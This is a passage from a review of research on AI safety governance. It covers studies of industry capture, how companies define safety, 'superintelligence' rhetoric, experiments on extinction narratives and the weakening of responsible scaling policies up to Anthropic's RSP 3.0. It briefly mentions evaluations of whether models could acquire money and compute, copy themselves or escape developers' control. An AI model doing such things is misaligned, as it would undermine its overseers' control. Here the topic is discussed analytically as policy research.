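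In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set a higher standard for capture: a policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it through a particular mechanism. They conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts in January and February 2024. One was with a current congressional staffer, one was with a former staffer, and the rest were with academics, researchers and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

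| Way for companies to influence policy | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing which risks matter | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Funding or collaborating with academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak rules or none at all, whereas the most common version of the charge in public argument is that large firms encourage strict rules to keep out small ones. Only three interviewees discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and one of them thought it hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

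The emphasis on agenda-setting fits the prediction that adopters apply an idea to their own problem instead of the originator's. Interviewees said that companies run workshops for officials about which harms deserve attention, and publish safety policies that regulators may take as their starting point. Companies also prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else. One interviewee compared this to debating strategy with an army that collects all the statistics.

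Wei and colleagues chose some interviewees through people they knew, and they studied only the influence of companies. They note that other interests can influence policy differently, and cite the work of Ahmed's group as an example. Their own study had ties to such interests. Wei held a fellowship at RAND, the research organisation that paid for the study out of gifts, and Open Philanthropy has funded RAND's work on AI.

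In the more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach the much less reassuring conclusion that the companies' influence now threatens the rule of law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists some of the evidence, including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers, political donations, former policymakers who went to work for AI firms, and officials who owned shares in companies under regulation. Two years of rapid growth in the industry and the choice of evidence may each explain part of the difference from 2024. A donation or a hire shows that a company had an opportunity to influence policy, but not that the policy changed.

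### Capture or recruitment?

Dal Bó's definition does not limit capture to companies, so critics can also apply it to the safety network. Metcalf describes a deliberate effort to draw scientists and policy staff into one ideology, which leaves less room for other views. On this reading, a few wealthy donors paid for the forums, training, non-profits and fellowships, and officials who asked for independent advice heard the same opinion from several people.

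The other reading is that governments needed people who could test advanced AI systems, and hardly anyone else had been working on the problem. Transformer criticizes the field's insularity but also describes close ties as unsurprising in a small group that worked almost alone for nearly a decade. Molecular biology had similar close ties in 1974, when the NIH's advisers often worked in the same few laboratories as the people whose research they advised on.

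Evidence on four questions would help to separate the two readings.

| Question | Ordinary recruitment | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the post? | An agency, which then looked for candidates | A donor, who offered the agency a person and a salary |
| Who else could have done the work? | Hardly anyone | Qualified people whom nobody asked |
| What happens when the agency and the network disagree? | Recruits support the agency | Recruits support the network |
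| What happens when more people have the skills? | The agency hires from more places | The same few organisations keep supplying staff |

On the first question, the American institute looks mostly like recruitment rather than capture. The White House decided to create it and chose its director, Elizabeth Kelly, from its own staff. But the institute was short of money, which favoured candidates whom somebody else would pay and so helps any cause with rich supporters. Fellowship programmes look more like capture, because the sponsor chooses the subject and selects the candidates before any government office considers them.

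The size of the pool of experts depended on the work. Few people could test whether a model can help to make a weapon or escape its developers' control. Many more were qualified to decide which dangers a government should test for, including the kind of specialists whom Galanos interviewed and people who study discrimination, labour or consumer protection. The job advertisements in *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* suggest that employers are still working out what counts as expertise in AI safety, so an agency that hires a scarce expert may also be letting that expert define it.

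None of these studies followed recruits through a serious disagreement between their office and their former colleagues, which would be the most informative test. The last question has become answerable only recently, because the number of trained people has grown quickly and scarcity is a weaker excuse than it was in 2023. But effective altruist donors paid for much of the training, including the scholars programme whose applications rose twentyfold, so an agency could now choose among far more candidates and still draw on the same network.

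Anyone arguing for capture must also explain why the network got so little of what its more radical members wanted. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, notes that the 2023 letter calling for a pause drew headlines but did nothing to slow the technology. If the network captured anything, it was more likely the choice of which risks officials discussed than their final decisions.

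### Would policy have been different?

Ahmed told Hendrix in May 2024 that the community's influence on the media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective". Frazier published his doubts the same month. Ahmed was describing how far the ideas had spread, while Frazier was looking for changes in what companies and governments did. Neither could say what would have happened without the community, and more interviews would not have answered that question.

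The European Union shows why influence is difficult to trace. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction. The speaker, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, used the warning's own words, so there is no doubt that it had reached her. But the Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the warning was published. In 2024 the Commission also made Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on extinction risk, chair of a group drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. He was one of the most eminent computer scientists in the world, and might well have been chosen even if he had never spoken about extinction.

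Reich's account of the American testing agreements raises the same problem. He took no part in the negotiations but believes they were easy, because a company whose model the government has examined can say it isn't judging its own work. The tests mainly concerned weapons and cyberattacks, which worry security officials in any administration. This suggests the government might have arranged some kind of testing without help from the safety community. But Reich also names Ben Buchanan as a chief architect of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Buchanan came to the White House from a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to establish. Buchanan was also an established scholar of cyberwarfare, so his role could reflect either the safety community's influence or the government's own security concerns.

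People's own accounts are a poor guide to questions like this. Donors and fellows want to believe their work mattered, critics of the network have reasons to make it sound powerful, and officials like to think they made up their own minds. Better evidence would come from comparing similar offices that did and did not receive fellows, especially if a programme assigned them at random, or from successive drafts of a policy with a record of who proposed each change. For the 2023 order, the public can start requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030.

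## Text analysis and experiments: what official documents say and how the public responds

Documents preserve exact wording and dates, which interviewees may misremember, so several researchers have compared what AI companies, governments and campaigners publish about safety, ethics and the future. Others have run experiments to see how the public responds to the same claims.

### Seventy-five company documents

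Researchers who study many documents usually begin by coding them, which means attaching short labels to passages. A paragraph on how a company limits misuse might get the label "mitigation measures". The labels and their definitions make up a codebook. After coding every document with the same codebook, researchers can collect all the passages under one label and compare them. Two people often label the same sentence differently, so in a careful study at least two researchers code a sample separately, compare the results and clarify the definitions.

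In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) used this method to find out what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mean by safety. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each. They left out marketing, duplicates and pages by outside authors. They finished collecting in July 2025 with 75 documents, mostly announcements and opinion pieces. Two of the researchers separately coded five documents from each company, revised the codebook and repeated the exercise, and one of them then coded the whole set. In further rounds of reading, they examined the companies' language, such as metaphors, and what the companies left unsaid.

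The companies spread responsibility among themselves, their users, governments and civil society. They said much less about accountability, which the researchers define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that AI has caused. The documents contain many promises to prevent harm but little about who would face consequences if prevention failed. The companies welcomed regulation, but with conditions. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments not to change liability law until thorough research had shown that existing law was failing.

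Passages from OpenAI and Google show firms borrowing earlier ideas. OpenAI's 2018 Charter says that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. It argues that advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter thus moves from fearing a technology to building it, and it does so in an official text instead of a founder's recollections. Google cited the Asilomar conference and the Outer Space Treaty to show how voluntary and international norms had made risky technologies manageable. Neither is a good precedent for voluntary rules. The treaty is binding law, and the Asilomar precautions had force because the NIH made them a condition of its grants.

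The study's finding about accountability is its most solid, because the researchers published their documents and codebook, and anyone can check whether a document says who will pay for harm. Other findings partly reflect the method. Searching for "responsibility" favors documents on that subject, and Google's search engine ranked the results for all three companies, including Google. The researchers also assumed from the start that companies use language to keep power. Google wrote that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the decisions to companies "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this as strengthening Google's authority over everything else. That may be right, but on that reading it is hard to see what Google could have written that would count as giving up authority.

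### How "safety" widened

Companies and governments can agree on safety partly because the word now covers so much. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain this with a theory from psychology. Concept creep, a term Nick Haslam introduced in 2016, is the gradual widening in meaning of words related to harm. Creep is vertical when people apply a word to milder cases and horizontal when they apply it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. People later applied it to single or unintended acts (vertical creep) and to the behaviour of adults at work or online (horizontal creep).

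Fearnley and Habli start from the definition of safety used by engineers and in industrial standards, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find vertical creep where researchers count a chatbot's effects on mood or loneliness as safety problems, and horizontal creep towards systemic injustice, such as discriminatory hiring software, and towards human extinction.

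The article's examples show that people now use "safety" for all these things. They don't show when each meaning arrived or how common it is, because the article doesn't count uses or follow the word through dated texts. Yudkowsky and his readers started with extinction rather than the engineers' definition, and saw bias as the later addition. The philosopher John Tasioulas made the opposite kind of complaint after the British government's AI summit in 2023, saying that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Each group can fairly accuse another of stretching the word. It is also debatable whether extinction lies outside the engineers' definition, since it would be harm to human health on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that the warnings also concern people's loss of control over their own future, which engineers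 did not traditionally count as harm.

In one example, they misquote the EU's AI Act as banning manipulative systems that cause "physical or psychological harm". This wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, while the Act adopted in 2024 refers to "significant harm". Legislators thus widened the concept to include more kinds of harm, but narrowed it by requiring the harm to be serious.

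Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether widening the definition of safety is good. One benefit is that developers writing a "safety case" must say which harms it covers. Engineers in dangerous industries write these structured arguments, with evidence, to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One drawback is "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Official usage can also narrow, as it did when Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had listed discrimination among its concerns, replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

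### Two essays and three manifestos

Other researchers have read a few texts closely instead of coding many. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* promises a new era of prosperity in about a thousand words. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about ten times as long and more cautious in tone.

Barkett finds the same four moves in both texts. Each writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei, for example, says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts that the human lifespan will double. Each presents advanced AI as the next stage of a history already under way, which obscures the decisions of particular companies and investors. Each admits to dangers but treats them as obstacles that people will overcome. And each describes a future that a company like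 his own must build, without mentioning competitors, revenue or investors.

Both men had signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, less than a year and a half before the essays. They may have believed the warning and the promise equally, but the difference between the statement and the essays resembles what Joly found among promoters of genetically modified crops, who told different audiences different stories about the same technology.

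Barkett concludes that the pattern comes from the companies' position and not only from their leaders' choices. Two essays are thin evidence for this. Altman's came out first, so Amodei could have read it, and their companies compete for the same investors and staff. Barkett concedes that imitation and market pressure may explain some of the similarity, and that he had no comparable company to contrast them with. He also proposes a useful test of whether a writer's caution is real, based on whether it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei partly passes, because he lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments and a shortage of data, and uses them to argue that AI would speed up biology only about tenfold. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes the optimistic figures look like the result of calculation.

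*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, compares one text from each of three camps. They chose MIRI to represent those who fear AI will cause human extinction, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to represent those who want to develop AI faster, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to represent critics of the harm AI already does.

| Text | What the future could be | Who should act | What happens otherwise |
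|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Human survival, if nobody builds uncontrollable AI | Governments, through an international halt | Extinction |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Abundance through endless growth | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Stagnation |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Technology that communities shape or refuse | Marginalised communities, with researchers as partners | Deeper inequality |

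Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of the three camps treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, which leaves too little room for experiment and gradual correction. This is a good observation, but "determinism" is the wrong word for part of it. MIRI makes a conditional forecast that extinction will follow if somebody builds a certain kind of machine. It would have no reason to ask governments for a halt if it thought the outcome was settled. A single text also cannot represent a whole camp, especially one as divided as the AI safety community.

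Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's comparison of national AI strategies, based on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments called AI inevitable and disruptive, but they based different political and economic plans on that view. Jasanoff and Kim found a similar pattern for nuclear power in the United States and South Korea.

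### "Ethical AI" in print and in public

Kerr, Barry and Kelleher (2020), in *Expectations of artificial intelligence and the performativity of ethics*, asked whether talk about ethical AI had changed anything. They analysed 41 documents published since 2011 in the EU, Britain and Ireland. The documents came from consultancies, the European Commission, research funders, expert consultations, public surveys, professional associations, and workers and whistle-blowers. Because they chose texts that set out an important actor's vision, the collection shows how claims moved between institutions but not how common any claim was.

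Hopeful claims about data and AI often began with consultants. An Irish government agency took its definition of "deep analytical talent" from a McKinsey report, and the European Commission cited McKinsey and Accenture in its 2018 plan for AI. Many accounts of influence lack this kind of evidence of contact. Some of the more worrying claims came from whistle-blowers such as Edward Snowden, who described what governments and companies were already doing with data. Others came from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, who warned between 2014 and 2018 about machines that might one day outthink people. European, British and American policy documents cited the three men widely, although none of them was an AI specialist.

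Ethics became a regular subject of the documents in 2016. The Ada Lovelace Institute opened in Britain to study it with £5 million over five years, while the Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, had received about £90 million by 2018. Professional associations revised their codes of conduct, and 52 experts drafted guidelines for "trustworthy AI" for the Commission. Consultants also began to recommend ethics, but none explained in their reports which problems a client would face or how to deal with them. Kerr and colleagues concluded that the guidelines were at best generically performative, meaning that people had adopted the language without changing what they did. They thought talk of ethics mainly served to reassure investors and the public.

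They have good evidence that the language spread, but less evidence about practice, because they did not observe developers at work. They note that a 76-page manual for data-mining projects mentions ethics once, but the manual dates from 2000, so it cannot show whether developers ignored a discussion that began in 2016. Their stronger evidence is that the new professional codes offered few practical solutions and no clear penalties. They also cite social media, where companies spoke of automatic moderation while badly paid workers made many of the difficult decisions.

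Their verdict also reflects when it was made. In 2024 the EU's AI Act turned several principles from the Commission's guidelines, such as transparency and human oversight, into legal duties, and its preamble refers to those guidelines. The guidelines' language helped prepare the law, though it had little effect in 2020.

For the second half of the study, the researchers surveyed 164 visitors to an AI exhibition at the Science Gallery in Dublin over one week in 2017. Three-quarters were between 18 and 34, and 70 per cent had degrees, so the answers come mainly from young, educated people who were interested enough in AI to visit the exhibition. Automation ranked first among both the benefits and the dangers that visitors named. They most often associated AI with robots and self-driving cars. Few had any experience of either, which suggests that public claims had shaped their ideas more than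 daily use had.

Over two-thirds of respondents agreed that it was possible to design AI ethically, but they were evenly split on whether designers could make it respect human dignity and values. Of ten ethical principles, they ranked safety, privacy, transparency and security highest and equity lowest. They most often said that industry controlled AI's design (28 per cent) and that governments should be responsible for its effects (23 per cent, with regulators at 21). Yet the documents showed governments and companies planning and paying for AI research together, so governments were also helping to develop the technology.

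### "Superintelligence", from warning to goal

The history of one word shows how a warning can become an ambition. In the 1960s I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Later writers often repeat the sentence without that condition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the word "superintelligence" by 1998, in an article that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites for the term. He made the term famous with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" and asked researchers to learn how to control such a system before anyone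 built one. He did not want a permanent ban, because he thought a controlled superintelligence could do immense good.

OpenAI at first adopted both the term "superintelligence" and the warning that came with it. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team, wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only declared product was a safe superintelligence.

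By 2025 the largest companies were using "superintelligence" to describe their own goals. Altman wrote in January that OpenAI was turning its aim beyond AGI "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and in June that it was a superintelligence research company "before anything else". Meta put its AI researchers into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", a much tamer idea than the one Bostrom had described. It would help people pursue their own aims, perhaps through a pair of glasses.

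MIRI's *The Problem*, also from 2025, used the same word, "superintelligence", for a machine that would probably kill everyone. That October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

Whether the companies diluted or inverted the idea of superintelligence depends on whose demand one compares with their use of it. Bostrom wanted the problem of control solved first, and the companies treat it as work to do along the way, so by his standard they diluted the idea. By the standard of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute in 2025, the companies inverted it, because they now use the name of the danger to recruit staff and raise money to build it. The simplest explanation for the change is that AI had improved. When systems came close to some definitions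 of AGI, ambitious companies needed a word for something more advanced, and the safety community had already supplied one.

### Intent, causes and conduct

A public text is weak evidence of what its author intended. Companies write for customers, regulators and recruits, and several people may edit a page before it appears. In his 2022 email about discouraging rivals, for example, Altman gave a motive that no press release would have included.

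Researchers can also learn little about causes from texts. Oldenburg and Papyshev point to similarities between the three manifestos and official policy, but write that they do not know whether the ideas reached policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else. Public consultations would be better material. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Onur Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act. Each response has an author and a date, and legislators revised the draft afterwards, so a researcher could compare what each group asked for with the changes made.

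A company's description of its tests does not prove that it ran them well, or that a bad result would have delayed a product. De and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what companies say to outsiders, not their internal practices. Records of incidents and of models a company decided not to release would be better evidence of its conduct.

Finally, an analyst can say what a text seems designed to make readers think, but not whether they think it. Barkett says this about the two essays. Experiments can test how readers respond, and researchers have run some on one of the most common accusations against the AI safety community.

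### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The accusation that talk of AI doom distracts from more pressing risks is older than the warnings of 2023. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, one participant said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about but do not make it the greatest risk. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" said that such talk suited technology companies and hindered regulation of the harm those companies were causing. *Big bang, low bar* replies to this editorial and notes that the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

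Critics make several claims at once. They may mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or job losses, that governments and donors do less about those problems, or that companies encourage the confusion on purpose. Evidence against one of these claims does not refute the others.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether such narratives distract individuals from AI's present harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 3,000, half of them British. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans and partly repeated the other two. The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either extinction and catastrophe,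 present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content differed.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows the effect of the headlines about extinction. A low p-value, usually one below 0.05, means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and because a few of so many tests will look positive by luck, they adjusted the p-values to make the tests stricter.

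| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
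| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one result suggests that they also distracted people from present harms. Ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and this effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. The unadjusted p-values from that experiment imply that the headlines are unlikely to have lowered concern about present harms by more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. All four groups in the third experiment also thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

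This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people less concerned about bias. It is weaker evidence about competition for attention, because people can express concern about every risk on a rating scale, while a parliament has limited time. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the outcomes, which forces a choice, but the published article bases its conclusion on the ratings. Participants read the headlines once, and the headlines imitated those of a newspaper, not statements from a company spokesman, whom readers might trust more or less.

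The article's title and a LessWrong post both leave out the qualifications on Hoes and Gilardi's result. The body of the article reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction and mixed effects on present harms, but the title states that the narratives do not distract. The LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, says that the common claim "simply is not true". The certainty trough predicts this loss of qualifications, and the community that benefited from the result was as prone to it as any company.

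*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. Other research on the public agrees with the experiments about what people fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they had a practical interest in which messages work.

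The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. Most of the rise came between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT and the warnings of extinction both reached a mass audience, so polls cannot separate their effects. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* adds that many people say they are equally excited and concerned when surveys offer that option.

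The evidence on governments and donors is less complete, and it is mixed. When Britain held its AI summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophic risks, and the organisers said that other bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. They seem to have chosen one subject over the other, although an international meeting has some reason to focus on dangers that no country can handle alone. President Biden's executive order, issued two days before the summit opened, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. On the summit's first day, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that included present harms. None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings, but critics were wrong to expect present harms to vanish from policy in 2023.

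The charge that companies deliberately distract the public is the hardest to test. The documents that De and colleagues collected discuss bias and misinformation as well as biological weapons, so the companies did not ignore ordinary harms in favour of extraordinary ones. But when Anthropic asked for "surgical" regulation, it warned that rules against catastrophe must not bring burdens "unrelated to the issues at hand". A critic can call this an attempt to keep everything except catastrophe out of the law, but it could equally be sensible advice about how to pass a difficult bill. Lobbying records are better evidence than anything the company publishes about safety, because they would show whether it also opposed separate laws on discrimination or privacy.

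## The promise to pause: from evaluators' proposal to company policy and law

A promise to stop is easier to check than a general statement about safety, because whoever makes it has to name a condition and an action. In 2023, AI safety researchers asked developers to promise to stop scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power, whenever their safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Anthropic made the promise that September, and other companies and several governments modelled their own documents on Anthropic's. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026.

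### Two ways to ask for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The halt was to be "public and verifiable" and cover all the important developers, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the halt, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit them. The signatories quoted a recent essay in which OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and argued that this point had arrived.

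No major laboratory paused. The signatories had tied the pause to a date and to one existing model, GPT-4, so a developer who thought GPT-4 harmless had no reason to join.

ARC Evals, the model-testing project that later became METR, tied the pause to test results instead. Its staff had tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude could acquire money and computing power and copy themselves. On September 26, 2023, the group published a description of a "responsible scaling policy". A developer with such a policy decides in advance which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. It also explains how it will test for the capabilities, what it will do if it finds them and how outsiders can check.

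This version asked less of companies than the letter did. It applied to one developer at a time, and a company that expected the tests to find nothing could sign without expecting to pause. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who feared AI accepted such policies as a compromise, under which companies could go ahead for now because they had agreed to stop later. The compromise depended on the quality of the tests and on the companies' willingness to act on the results.

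### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, a week before ARC Evals explained the concept in public. The two organisations had probably been in contact, since they arrived at the same name and structure in the same month. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safeguards for a level.

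The promise had a narrow exception from the beginning. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund quote a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe.

For a while the policy changed what the company did. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and put the ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025. In MacKenzie's terms this was effective use, because the policy led the company to redirect staff and money.

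Anthropic also loosened the policy in small steps. The second version, from October 2024, required tests every six months instead of every three, because Anthropic had found that the shorter cycle led its teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. A much wider emergency exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then press the US government to act. In May 2025, the month in which ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by any sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic published each of these changes and usually gave a sensible reason, but most of them made the promise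 easier to keep.

### From company policy to law

OpenAI published a similar document in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. People in the field now call these documents frontier safety frameworks. Each is a developer's published policy stating which safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities in its frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time or close to it.

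The idea reached governments almost unchanged at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The frameworks would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. Several missed the deadline without penalty.

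The definition of a framework also became weaker as the industry adopted the idea. ARC Evals had asked when it would be too dangerous to continue. The Frontier Model Forum, set up by the leading developers, describes frameworks as guidelines for managing risk that explain how test results "connect to decisions about model development or deployment". A company could meet that definition without promising to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its own framework, under which it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

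Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic and describe the frameworks as a foundation for laws in the European Union, California and New York. The laws differ in how much of the original demand they kept.

The EU kept the most of the evaluators' proposal. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can use a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they do. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must act, for example by keeping the model off the market or withdrawing it. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must satisfy the European Commission by other means. Developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, though officials can challenge those criteria.

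California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. However, lawmakers did not specify what a framework must forbid, and a developer can weaken or withdraw its promises without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

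The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

American lawmakers were more exact than the evaluators about deadlines, revenue thresholds and fines, but left out the duty to pause. The NIH's 1976 rules were also more exact than the scientists' proposals, but they kept the scientists' demands. One difference is that the NIH was funding the research. Another is that AI companies had much to lose from a binding pause and could lobby against it, whereas the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1976.

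### Version 3.0 against the old policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company keeps the old texts online, so anyone can compare them. The coding below compares the third version with what Anthropic had promised under versions 1 and 2, and marks each clause as kept, weakened, dropped or added.

| Clause | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 | Coding |
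|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop training or deployment if safeguards fall short, with an exception for reckless rivals | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals can show they are safe | Dropped as a general promise |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required for models past the weapons threshold | Maintained or improved, whatever rivals do | Kept |
| Later safeguard tiers | ASL-4 and above, named but largely undefined | No fixed list; developers should make a "strong argument" for safety | Dropped |
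| Protection against theft by states | Required of Anthropic at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry | Weakened |
| AI research threshold | AI that can do the work of an entry-level researcher; Anthropic must then make a safety case | AI that doubles the pace of AI progress; no promised case | Weakened |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Left out | Dropped |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, staff complaints, yearly outside check of procedure | Required | Required | Kept |
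| Risk reports | Occasional reports on single models | Every three to six months, including some models in internal use | Added |
| Safety roadmap | None | Public goals that are not binding | Added |
| Matching rivals' safeguards | None | A "significant effort" if the cost is similar, with no promised delay | Added |

The pause is the hardest clause to code, because Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts from looser ones and will tighten them only if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead. The burden of proof now falls on the case for stopping rather than the case for continuing. Anthropic would also need "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it concedes that it will often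 lack the information to tell. In April it added a note to version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this is not a promise, since every company has that freedom.

Anthropic never defined the later tiers in much detail. In 2023 it committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it left the tier mostly blank, and it now considers fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". In 2025 nobody knew what would next trigger the promised pause.

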